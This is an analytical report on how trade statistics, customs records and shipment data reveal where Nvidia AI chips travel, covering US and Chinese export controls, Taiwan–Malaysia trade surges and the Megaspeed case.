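# Trade, customs and smuggling data as evidence of where AI chips go

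## How AI chips travel from factory to data centre, and who records them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those on the market, including the H100 and the newer B200; Google's TPU is a rival design. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and since 2025 Beijing has also limited what Chinese companies may buy. Governments, journalists and researchers who want to know where the chips end up have to rely on records made for other purposes, such as collecting duty or reporting revenue to shareholders. They have mostly looked at Nvidia chips reaching China through third countries.

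### From wafer to rack

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) etches the processor for Nvidia's H100 chip onto a silicon wafer at a plant in Taiwan. The plant's production system logs the batch, the wafer and the number of chips that pass testing. No later record gives a more accurate count of output, but TSMC and Nvidia keep it private. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-speed memory, mostly from South Korea, and a second round of test results shows how many finished chips leave the line.

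Contract manufacturers mount the finished chip on a module. Server builders such as Supermicro, Dell or Taiwan's Quanta then fit eight of these modules into a standard H100 server, along with ordinary processors and network cards. (Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, also comes as a rack of 72 linked chips.) The module, board and server each carry a serial number, and the builder's records link them. Someone who finds an H100 in Shenzhen could therefore trace it to its first buyer with help from the builder or Nvidia. The serial number is of little use without that help, and its label can be removed.

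Nvidia rarely sells to whoever will run the chip. It usually invoices a server builder or a distributor, which invoices a cloud company or a reseller, which may invoice another buyer. Each firm keeps its own invoices and sees only its direct suppliers and customers.

Customs authorities collect records when the server crosses a border. The exporter, or a freight forwarder acting for it, files an export declaration that lists the goods, their product code and value, the destination, and the consignee (the party due to receive them). The importer files an import entry on arrival. Customs officers open few of the boxes, so both forms mostly record what the trader chose to write. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US case in which the defendants allegedly named freight forwarders as the final recipients of chips bound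 for China.

The United States often has no customs record of an AI chip's movements. A server built in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia never enters the United States, so nobody files a declaration with US customs. US export law still covers the server, because the US government claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. If the sale needs a US licence, the application is recorded at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Otherwise, the US government may have no record of the sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which suggests that BIS was not already receiving all of this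 information.

At the data centre, the operator enters the server in an asset register with its serial number, rack position and installation date. An insurer or a lender may see that register. If the operator rents the server out, it also holds the customer's contract and may have logs of who connected and from where. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider keeping such logs because the outcome of an enforcement investigation may depend on them, which suggests that some operators may not have them.

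### Units for adding chips together

Chips differ so much in power that a bare count misleads. US regulators measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP): its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

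TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

The H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result for both. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but that figure doesn't count under the regulation.

Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit of computing power equal to one H100. Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,832 gives a rough conversion. A B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, or about 2.3 H100e. The H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, or 0.15 H100e. This conversion accounts only for arithmetic speed. The H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100 does, which can matter more than arithmetic speed when a company is running a finished model, so 0.15 understates the H20's usefulness for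 that work.

A compute stock is the AI computing power that a country or company holds at a given date. A flow is what enters or leaves in a given period. For a country the two fit together in one line:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + chips made at home + imports − exports − chips scrapped or broken.

Trade records cover only the declared imports and exports in that sum. Some of the rest is diversion, sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or licensed. CNAS considers two routes most likely at large scale. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, real cloud companies set up as fronts buy in bulk from server builders or chipmakers and pass on part of the order. Transshipment, moving goods through an intermediate country on the way to their destination, looks similar in trade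 records but can be lawful. Singapore and Hong Kong have handled other countries' goods for generations, so a large flow of servers through either port is a reason to look further but is weak evidence of smuggling by itself.

### Where, whose, billed to whom, used by whom

Suppose a trading company in Singapore orders an eight-chip server from a builder in Taiwan. The builder bills the Singapore company and flies the server to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. A Malaysian data-centre company buys the server from the trader, installs it, and rents it to an AI firm in Shenzhen.

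| Question | Answer | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Malaysia | Malaysian import entry; the data centre's asset register |
| Who owns it? | A Malaysian company | Sale contract, company accounts, perhaps a lender's files |
| Whom did the seller bill? | A Singapore company | The server builder's invoice |
| Who uses it? | A Chinese firm | Rental contract and access logs |

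All four answers are correct, but the answer to one question can't be used as the answer to another. For example, it would be a mistake to assume that chips billed to Singapore are in Singapore, or that they are in China because so many have gone missing in Singapore. Someone who combines the sources carelessly could also count the same eight chips three times, once in each country.

The Shenzhen firm uses chips in another country remotely, over a network, so no goods cross a border and customs offices have nothing to record. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. It also reports a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia, whose customer would be ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese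 owner. If Wang's estimate is roughly right, a count of the chips inside China will differ by a large margin from a count of the chips available to Chinese firms, even if every customs form is accurate.

In China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu said that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". This was a fair summary for rented chips until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a change. It was too simple for purchased chips, because the nationality of the buyer's parent company had already mattered for three years.

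### The American controls

The motive for hiding shipments dates from 7 October 2022, when BIS began to require licences for sending advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. The rule covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. One of its criteria was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia reduced that speed in the A800 and H800, which it sold to China instead.

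The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed the gap with a second rule, issued that October and in force from 17 November. The rule dropped the data-exchange test and relied on TPP and a chip's processing power per square millimetre. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just under another of the rule's limits, 2,400.

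The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many countries in the Middle East, Central Asia and elsewhere, and to companies with a parent in China wherever they operate. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the list until November 2026, when a new rule added them over the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So for three years a company without a Chinese parent could receive H100s in Johor, Malaysia, without a US licence. Investigators therefore have no licence files for such shipments, even though these countries matter most for tracing smuggled chips.

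In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. CNAS expected smuggled chips to make up a larger share of China's new computing power because the best legal alternative was no longer available. In July the government said it would grant H20 licences, and in December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy some stronger chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the December announcement into law on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously refused licences for China by default, but would now judge each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory, qualifies, but Blackwell chips do not. Applicants must show that the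 sale will not make American customers wait longer. They must also keep shipments to China and Macau to at most half of what they ship to customers in the United States, and list any remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places.

The January rule produces unusually good records. Only exports from the United States qualify, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States and leave again, which creates an import entry, a test report and an export declaration. A direct flight from Taipei would create none of these in the United States. The applicant must also tell BIS how many units of the product it has shipped to American customers, a figure that Nvidia does not publish.

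The same rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations abroad. On paper, a Chinese firm could therefore hope to get H200s for Shenzhen but not for its own data centre in Johor. Some exporters doubted that the restriction on operations abroad still applied, because in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had folded it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger scheme of worldwide licensing, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that scheme's new requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement had applied without a break since November 2023. The guidance did not oblige legitimate data centres to switch off chips they already had. The year of confusion affects how to read the trade data, because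 some exporters who sold to Chinese subsidiaries in that period may have thought the sales legal and had no reason to disguise the paperwork.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

China has its own reasons to keep Nvidia chips out, mainly that it wants to build up domestic chipmakers and depend less on American technology. Its resistance became public in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. After the United States began allowing H200 exports to China, China's restrictions became tighter than the American ones. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

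James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described small first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. According to James, Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of each allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese officials also seem more willing to allow imports of weaker chips. Liu, in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, reported signs that some firms might get permission to buy a new Nvidia chip for professional workstations.

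About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had each received around 10,000, and small quantities had entered China by indirect routes, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. H200s were so scarce on the unofficial market that a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Nvidia told analysts on 17 November that it had stopped shipping this generation of chips to China and expected no further licensed sales. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter just ended. In late November Kok and colleagues still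 described access to Nvidia chips inside China as uncertain.

Whether the Hong Kong stockpile has reached China depends on which border is used. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under an American licence the chips have arrived there, but Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so mainland import statistics do not include them. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 each, far too little for an H200, and Kessler's testimony in July makes large sales in earlier quarters unlikely. Perhaps Nvidia or a distributor still owned most of the stockpile and had not yet booked the sales, or the two sources gave Reuters too high a number. The invoices would settle the question, but they are private.

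## National trade statistics by product code

Most customs authorities publish monthly trade totals for each product and partner country. Since companies keep their invoices private, these totals are the easiest place to spot a sudden flow of servers. They are crude, though, because each total combines what many traders declared and leaves out their names.

### From a declaration to a monthly total

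Suppose a server builder in Taiwan flies one eight-chip H100 server, worth $270,000, to Johor, Malaysia. Taiwan's customs office adds the server's declared value to that month's other exports with the same product code and destination, and publishes the total. The recorded destination is the last one the exporter knew of or was willing to disclose. If someone later ships the server to another country, Taiwan's figure for exports to Malaysia stays the same.

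Malaysian import entries record the country where goods were made, which can differ from the last port of call. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia through Singapore may therefore count as an export to Singapore in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in Malaysia's. The recorded values also differ, because import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out.

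National trade figures come out quickly and are later revised. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2026) put December 2025 imports at 133.7 billion ringgit on 20 January. The next release, its *Monthly External Trade Statistics*, put January's imports at 125.5 billion ringgit, 5.2 billion less than December's, which implies that December's total had been revised down to 130.7 billion. That revision, about $700 million, is larger than the value of a $500 million server shipment, so anyone looking for missing servers on that scale should wait for the revised data.

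### Servers, boards and chips in the customs codes

The product codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), which nearly all trading countries use. The first four digits form a heading, such as 8471 for computers, and the next two narrow it down. Governments agree on those six digits and then add their own, so an analyst can compare countries only up to the sixth digit. Dell, for instance, lists one old Inspiron laptop under codes that all begin with 8471.30 but have different endings in different countries.

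No six-digit code is specific to AI hardware. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its boards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

| Goods | HS code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Complete AI server | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers; desktop computers sold without a screen |
| AI chip on a board or module | 8473.30, perhaps also 8471.80 | Gaming graphics cards, motherboards and other computer parts |
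| Bare AI chip | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, cars and household appliances |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | 8542.32 | Every other kind of memory chip |

Laptops have their own code, 8471.30, but many published figures are broken down only to the four-digit heading, 8471, which covers both a $600 laptop and a $270,000 server.

The trader chooses the product code. NVIDIA publishes a list of codes for its products but does not guarantee that they are right and leaves compliance to the user. Customs officers care about codes largely because duty depends on them, and computers and chips enter most countries duty-free whichever of these codes the trader picks. An honest mistake may therefore go unnoticed, and a smuggler can keep servers out of the statistics by declaring them as something else.

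Some countries add extra digits to product codes, which can help identify AI chips. Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40* describes an American export code just for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes Nvidia's AI chips. Exporters using it must report the number of units as well as the value. But the code covers bare chips, including those for gaming, and most AI chips leave Taiwan on boards or in servers without passing through the United States.

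### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

In spring 2025 several people noticed a jump in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia. *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), by the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce, put exports of "computer systems" at $2.401 billion in March, up from $161 million a year earlier. TrendForce also reported a separate series for "GPUs", which reached $2.74 billion in April. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gave the same series as $1.12 billion in January, $627 million in February and $1.96 billion in March. An X user, kakashiii111, compiled the GPU series from Taiwanese government data, so it records Taiwanese exports, although the headlines called them Malaysian imports.

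Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies computing power and AI policy, posted yet another figure for March.

| Label | Code given | March 2024 | March 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems (TrendForce) | 8471 | $161 million | $2.401 billion | not given |
| Likely AI chips (Heim, in Tom's Hardware) | 8471.8 | $402 million | $1.874 billion | not given |
| GPUs (kakashiii111, in Tom's Hardware) | none | not given | $1.96 billion | $2.74 billion |

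The 2025 column makes sense if Heim counted one part of heading 8471 and TrendForce counted all of it. The remaining $527 million would then be laptops, complete servers and other computers. Heim's code, 8471.80, is a catch-all for separate "units" of a computer. Taiwanese exporters were clearly declaring something expensive under it, and boards carrying several AI chips are a good candidate. Nvidia's own list would put AI hardware under other codes, with boards under 8473, but exports under 8473 came to only $61 million that month.

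The figures in the 2024 column are inconsistent, because part of heading 8471 can't be worth $402 million when the whole heading is worth $161 million. At least one of the figures must have the wrong code, month or coverage. The GPU series is within 5% of Heim's figure for March 2025, so it may use the same code with later corrections, or include foreign goods that Taiwan re-exported, but neither article states whether it does.

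Other totals also disagree. Beven's Economist story, *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, put GPU exports at $3.6 billion for the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024 by its account. But $3.6 billion is only about three-quarters of TrendForce's 2024 total of $4.877 billion. The growth rates are even less reliable. Tom's Hardware calculated a rise of 55,117% from March 2023 to March 2025, which is so large mainly because the starting value was just $3.4 million. Still, every version shows that Taiwan sent Malaysia around $2 billion of computer hardware in March 2025, several times as much as a year before.

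The data after April are less detailed, because the monthly press releases give only totals for all products or whole regions. The surge seems to have paused around the turn of the year. In January 2026 Malaysia's imports from Taiwan were lower than a year earlier, and its imports of capital goods, the category that should include servers, were down 20.7%.

Growth then returned. Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026) reported that Malaysia's imports reached a record 197.41 billion ringgit in October 2026, up 54.4% on the year. *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026) reported that Taiwan's exports to ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc that includes Malaysia, rose 83.8% to $18.46 billion in the same month.

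Some of the Taiwanese hardware in these totals probably goes into Malaysian factories and out again, so the totals can't be read as AI servers bound for Johor. Malaysia also makes electronics, and 報新聞's *馬來西亞出口首破2,000億令吉，對台灣出口年增175%* (2026) reports that its exports to Taiwan rose 175.2% in September 2026, to 21.45 billion ringgit. Its imports of intermediate goods rose 69.6%, mostly because of parts for machinery. Prices have also risen. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026) named higher electronics prices as one cause of that month's record. Continuing the 2025 series properly would require looking up the same code and destination in Taiwan's customs database for each month.

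### Converting dollars into chips

A rough conversion needs an assumed price and an assumed share of AI hardware:

number of GPUs = value of exports × share that is AI hardware ÷ price per GPU.

The price should include each GPU's portion of the server around it. One estimate, about $34,000, comes from dividing the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that the Singapore company Megaspeed imported from 2022 to 2025, a total given by the research group C4ADS (2026), by the number of GPUs it contained. If everything in the March GPU figure was AI hardware,

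$1.96 billion × 1 ÷ $34,000 ≈ 58,000 GPUs.

Neither assumption is safe. Tom's Hardware puts the newer B200 and B300 chips at around $50,000 each, before the rest of the server. A shipment of older or weaker chips might average $25,000. The March figure then gives the following numbers of GPUs:

| Price per GPU | All AI hardware | Three-quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 78,000 | 59,000 | 39,000 |
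| $34,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 | 29,000 |
| $50,000 | 39,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest. The choice of chip also affects estimates of computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The money that buys 58,000 H100s at $34,000 each buys only 39,000 B200s at $50,000 each, but each B200 counts as 2.3 H100e, so the B200s provide about 90,000 H100e compared with 58,000 for the H100s. An analyst who assumes a shipment contains H100s when it contains B200s will therefore overestimate the number of chips and underestimate their computing power.

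If Heim's code covered only $3.4 million of goods in March 2023, ordinary trade under it was tiny. Malaysia is unlikely to have suddenly wanted $1.9 billion of ordinary computer units, so the growth suggests a large AI share. But some of the growth could be network equipment and ordinary servers, which a new data centre needs alongside AI chips.

Weight would be a better check, since many customs databases publish it next to value. An H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $270,000 it is worth about $2,100 a kilogram. A packed laptop might be worth $280 a kilogram. Suppose a month's exports averaged $1,400 a kilogram and consisted only of these two products. The servers' share of the weight would be

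(1,400 − 280) ÷ (2,100 − 280) = 62%,

and their share of the value would be 62% × 2,100 ÷ 1,400, or about 92%. Real shipments are more varied than this, and a box of memory modules can be worth as much per kilogram as an AI server. The method would still expose a surge that was mostly laptops.

The $34,000 price was probably out of date by late 2026, because memory, a large part of a server's cost, had become much more expensive. Using the 2025 price to convert the value of 2026 exports into chips could therefore overstate the number of chips.

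### Comparing both sides of the border

Mirror statistics are the exporter's and the importer's figures for the same trade, set side by side. In principle they can reveal goods that left one country and never reached the other. The gap is

gap = M − X × (1 + f),

where M is what the importing country recorded from the exporter, X is what the exporting country recorded to the importer, and f is freight and insurance as a fraction of the goods' value. A negative gap means that some of the declared exports are missing from the importer's figures.

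Freight causes a large gap between reported export and import values for cheap, bulky goods, but a very small one for AI servers. Flying a 130-kilogram server at $10 a kilogram costs $1,300, or 0.5% of its value. Analysts who apply the 5% or 10% freight allowance common for other goods would find $90 million to $190 million of servers missing from a $2 billion flow, even if every one had arrived.

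Timing matters more, because a shipment can count as an export in one month and an import in the next. Suppose servers take three days to arrive and clear customs. Those that leave Taiwan in the last three days of March then count in Malaysia's April imports, and those that leave in the last three days of February count in its March imports. If trade is steady, the two effects cancel out. But the GPU series tripled between February and March 2025, so about $190 million of March exports would have counted in April, and only $67 million of February exports would have counted in March. Malaysia's March imports would then be about $120 million lower than Taiwan's March exports, even though no shipments were missing. Adding several months together removes most of this gap.

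Differences in classification can also create false gaps. If the exporter records servers under 8471.80 and the importer records them under 8471.50, Malaysia seems to be missing servers under one code and to have too many under the other. These errors cancel in the totals for heading 8471, which is a good reason to compare those totals before looking at narrower codes.

Free zones, where companies can store or process goods without paying duty, are harder to correct for. Some countries count goods as imports when they enter such a zone, and others count them only when they leave. A server that passes through a zone on its way to a third country may never be counted as an import.

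Re-exports distort trade statistics for Hong Kong in particular. If a Taiwanese exporter names Hong Kong as the destination and the goods continue to Shenzhen, Taiwan records an export to Hong Kong, while China records an import from Taiwan. Goods then seem to go missing in Hong Kong and appear as extra imports on the mainland. Taiwan's finance ministry combines exports to mainland China and Hong Kong, which totaled $20.44 billion in October 2026, and mirror comparisons should do the same.

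Malaysia's import figures provide a rough check on Taiwan's export figures. World's Top Exports puts Malaysia's imports of computers from all countries at $18.3 billion in 2025, up 78.8%. TradeInt, a data vendor, gives $17.64 billion for heading 8471. The 78.8% rise amounts to about $8 billion, so a large part of the surge in Taiwan's export figures also appears in Malaysia's import figures.

However, the GPU series reached $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. That pace would give $19.4 billion over the year, more than Malaysia's computer imports from all countries. Malaysian importers may have declared some of the hardware as computer parts, imports of which rose 57.4% to $7.1 billion. Some of it may have passed through Malaysia without being recorded as an import. The simplest explanation is that Taiwan's exports slowed after a rush in the spring, which would fit the weaker figures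 at the turn of the year. A monthly comparison of heading 8471, limited to goods of Taiwanese origin on the Malaysian side, would be a much stronger test.

Even a perfect match between export and import records wouldn't rule out smuggling. A smuggler can import servers into Malaysia openly, with both governments recording them correctly, and make a false declaration only when re-exporting them.

### Taiwan in United Nations data

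Researchers comparing many countries usually use UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database. Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, isn't a UN member, so the database lists its trade under "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified"). Someone who doesn't know this label might leave the most important exporter out of the analysis.

World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026) attributes 23.9% of the world's integrated circuit exports in 2024 to the entry "Other Asia, nes", ahead of China and South Korea. In practice almost all of this is Taiwan, so many researchers relabel the entry "Taiwan". GTAIC's *Taiwan Foreign Trade* is more cautious and rebuilds Taiwan's trade from its partners' figures, because the code can include other territories.

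The mirror test doesn't work on data rebuilt this way. If Taiwan's exports to Malaysia are estimated from Malaysia's import figures, the two will match even if servers went missing. World Trade Atlas also hides the gap, because it relies on BACI, a French dataset that merges the exporter's and importer's reports into one figure for each flow. Anyone looking for diversion needs Taiwan's own figures, which its government publishes separately.

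UN data also exaggerate the role of trading ports. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) used the UN's Comtrade database to rank chip exporters in 2023. Hong Kong came first with $194 billion and Taiwan second with $166 billion, but Hong Kong makes very few chips and mostly re-exports other countries' products. When Silverado Policy Accelerator's *2024 Trends in Global Semiconductor Trade* excluded re-exports, Taiwan was the leading exporter.

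### Korean memory as an early signal

South Korea's exports to Taiwan offer a way to estimate how many AI chips will soon be finished. Much of the high-speed memory in these chips travels from Korea to Taiwan for packaging, so memory shipments should rise weeks or months before the supply of finished chips does. Korea also publishes its trade data unusually quickly. Its trade ministry announced November 2026's exports on 1 December.

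The calculation would convert dollars to gigabytes, then gigabytes to chips. Suppose Korea sent Taiwan $1 billion of high-speed memory in a month at $10 a gigabyte. That would be 100 million gigabytes, enough for about 709,000 H200s at 141 gigabytes each. At $20 a gigabyte, the same $1 billion of memory would be enough for only about 355,000.

In 2026 chip prices moved enough to make export value a seriously unreliable guide to quantity. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) reported chip exports of $62.98 billion, up 264.9% on the year, and attributed the rise to higher prices as well as demand. Korean factories certainly didn't make 3.6 times as many chips. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) gave the growth as 259% on the same dollar value, so the two reports must have used different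 figures for November 2025. Weight in kilograms, where available, would be a safer guide than value.

The national total also covers every kind of chip and every destination. Even memory exports to Taiwan alone would include ordinary memory for phones and computers, which shares code 8542.32 with the high-speed type. Some of the high-speed memory goes into Google's and AMD's chips. The American company Micron makes some of its memory in Taiwan, so that portion doesn't cross a border before packaging. The signal could help check an estimate of world AI chip production, but it can't show which country will receive the chips.

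### Diversion or data centres?

Many of the people who publicised Malaysia's surge suspected that the hardware was continuing to China. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Taiwan's exports took off in December 2023, just after the stricter American rule came into force. US officials were also worried, and in March 2025 they asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). A month earlier, police in Singapore had arrested three men over $390 million of servers containing Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say the servers went to Singaporean companies and then to Malaysia. Beven reported that nobody knew whether Malaysia was the final destination.

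The other explanation is that Malaysia was filling data centres. Beven cites the property consultancy Knight Frank, which counted 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Johor at the start of 2021 and over 1,500 three years later, including projects that were unfinished or only planned. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had all moved in. At $34,000 a GPU, the $6.45 billion of exports in early 2025 would be about 190,000 GPUs. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the GPUs would need roughly 250 megawatts before cooling. Johor's planned capacity was more than enough, but it is unclear how much of it was ready by April.

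The timing fits both explanations, because once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips at home, they had reason both to smuggle them and to rent them in Malaysia. The spring rush fits both too. Heim suggested that buyers might be hurrying to beat the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and honest cloud companies and smugglers would both have wanted their servers before then. He also raised the possibility that Malaysian companies were processing the hardware before sending it elsewhere.

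Some Chinese companies were expanding in Malaysia. TradeInt lists ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary among the country's largest importers in 2025, with $5.09 billion of goods. This favours the data-centre explanation, because a company with its own operations in Malaysia has a clear use for servers there. But the total doesn't show how much of the equipment contained AI chips, and the subsidiary needed an American licence for the most powerful ones because its parent is Chinese.

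Direct evidence of diversion covers much less trade by value. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, about 0.2% of what Taiwan sent Malaysia in four months. C4ADS thinks its findings understate the true volume, and smugglers try not to leave records, so the small total is only weak evidence that little is being diverted. Still, the case for large-scale diversion through Malaysia has to rest on other evidence.

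Malaysia's exports should be more informative than its imports. Re-exports, which are foreign goods that leave without much change, rose 51.5% in the year to January 2026 and made up 26.1% of all exports, but these figures cover every product and destination. A rise in re-exports of computers to Hong Kong, mainland China or Thailand a few weeks after the shipments from Taiwan would make diversion much more likely. The lack of a rise would be weaker evidence for the data-centre explanation, because a smuggler could declare the servers as something else.

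Even if the servers stayed in Malaysia, the figures wouldn't show who was using them. Fortune (2025) recounted the Wall Street Journal's finding that Chinese engineers flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips and take the models home.

The export figures set a rough upper limit on diversion by this route. If all the exports in the GPU series for the first four months of 2025 had been AI hardware that then went to China, they would amount to about 190,000 GPUs at $34,000 each, or 260,000 at $25,000. The limit applies only to hardware that exporters declared under the right code as going from Taiwan to Malaysia. Servers that went to Singapore first, like those in the $390 million case, could be missing from the series.

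## Customs records of single shipments and the Megaspeed case

Taiwan's trade totals show around $2 billion of computer hardware going to Malaysia in a month, but not who bought it. The buyers are named in the shipment records behind those totals. Each record is the customs entry for one consignment and lists the trader, the goods, the value and often the quantity. Most governments keep these records confidential, but enough end up in commercial databases that journalists have been able to trace billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware to a single Singapore company, Megaspeed.

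### What a shipment record contains

The fields differ from country to country. A record of four H100 servers arriving in Malaysia might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 April 2025 |
| Importer | A data-centre company in Johor |
| Supplier | A server builder in Taipei |
| Country of origin | Taiwan |
| HS code | 8471.50 |
| Description | GPU server, 8 × H100 80GB |
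| Quantity | 4 units |
| Weight | 520 kg |
| Declared value | $1,080,000 |

An analyst can check whether these entries fit together. Four servers with eight GPUs each make 32 GPUs, at $33,750 per GPU. The weight of 130 kilograms per server is right for an H100 server. If the importer had written only "computer equipment", the value of about $2,100 a kilogram would still suggest AI servers, but the analyst couldn't tell whether they contained H100s or H200s.

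The quantity in a customs record needs the most care. Four "units" could be four loose chips, four servers with a total of 32 chips, or four Blackwell racks with a total of 288, and the declared value is often the only clue to which. Records also rarely include serial numbers, so they don't prove that the four servers a company imports in April are the same four it exports in May, though they probably are.

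### Who releases the records and who sells them

US customs supplies the cargo lists of arriving ships to paying subscribers. The lists give the sender, the recipient, a description and the weight, but not the value, and a company can ask customs to withhold its name. Air cargo lists are private, and AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air, so the US data are of little use for tracing them.

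Some customs agencies publish or sell their records. In other countries, officials, port operators or brokers pass them on, with or without permission, and data vendors seldom explain how they got a particular file. Firms such as ImportGenius and Big Trade Data collect the files, translate the descriptions, merge different spellings of a company's name and sell access to the searchable database.

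Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China don't release customs records that name companies. These gaps are serious because Taiwan builds many of the servers, Singapore companies buy them, and Hong Kong is a common last stop before the mainland. Researchers can recover part of this trade from the records of trading partners, since a Malaysian import record may name the Taiwanese supplier. But a server that flew from Taipei to Singapore, then to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, would not appear in the databases.

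Governments can read their own customs files in full, but even they lose track of goods that leave the country. Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for information to find out whether the $390 million of servers in the Singapore case had stayed in Malaysia, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed rents out AI computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba. It was once the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that 7Road sold Megaspeed to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singaporean shell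 company owned by Tan Yong Pong. Four days later Megaspeed became an Nvidia Cloud Partner. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash.

If Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, its purchases could have been illegal even if every server stayed in Malaysia, because the United States requires a licence for sales to such companies. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS says its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, which is a much weaker claim than saying the company is Chinese.

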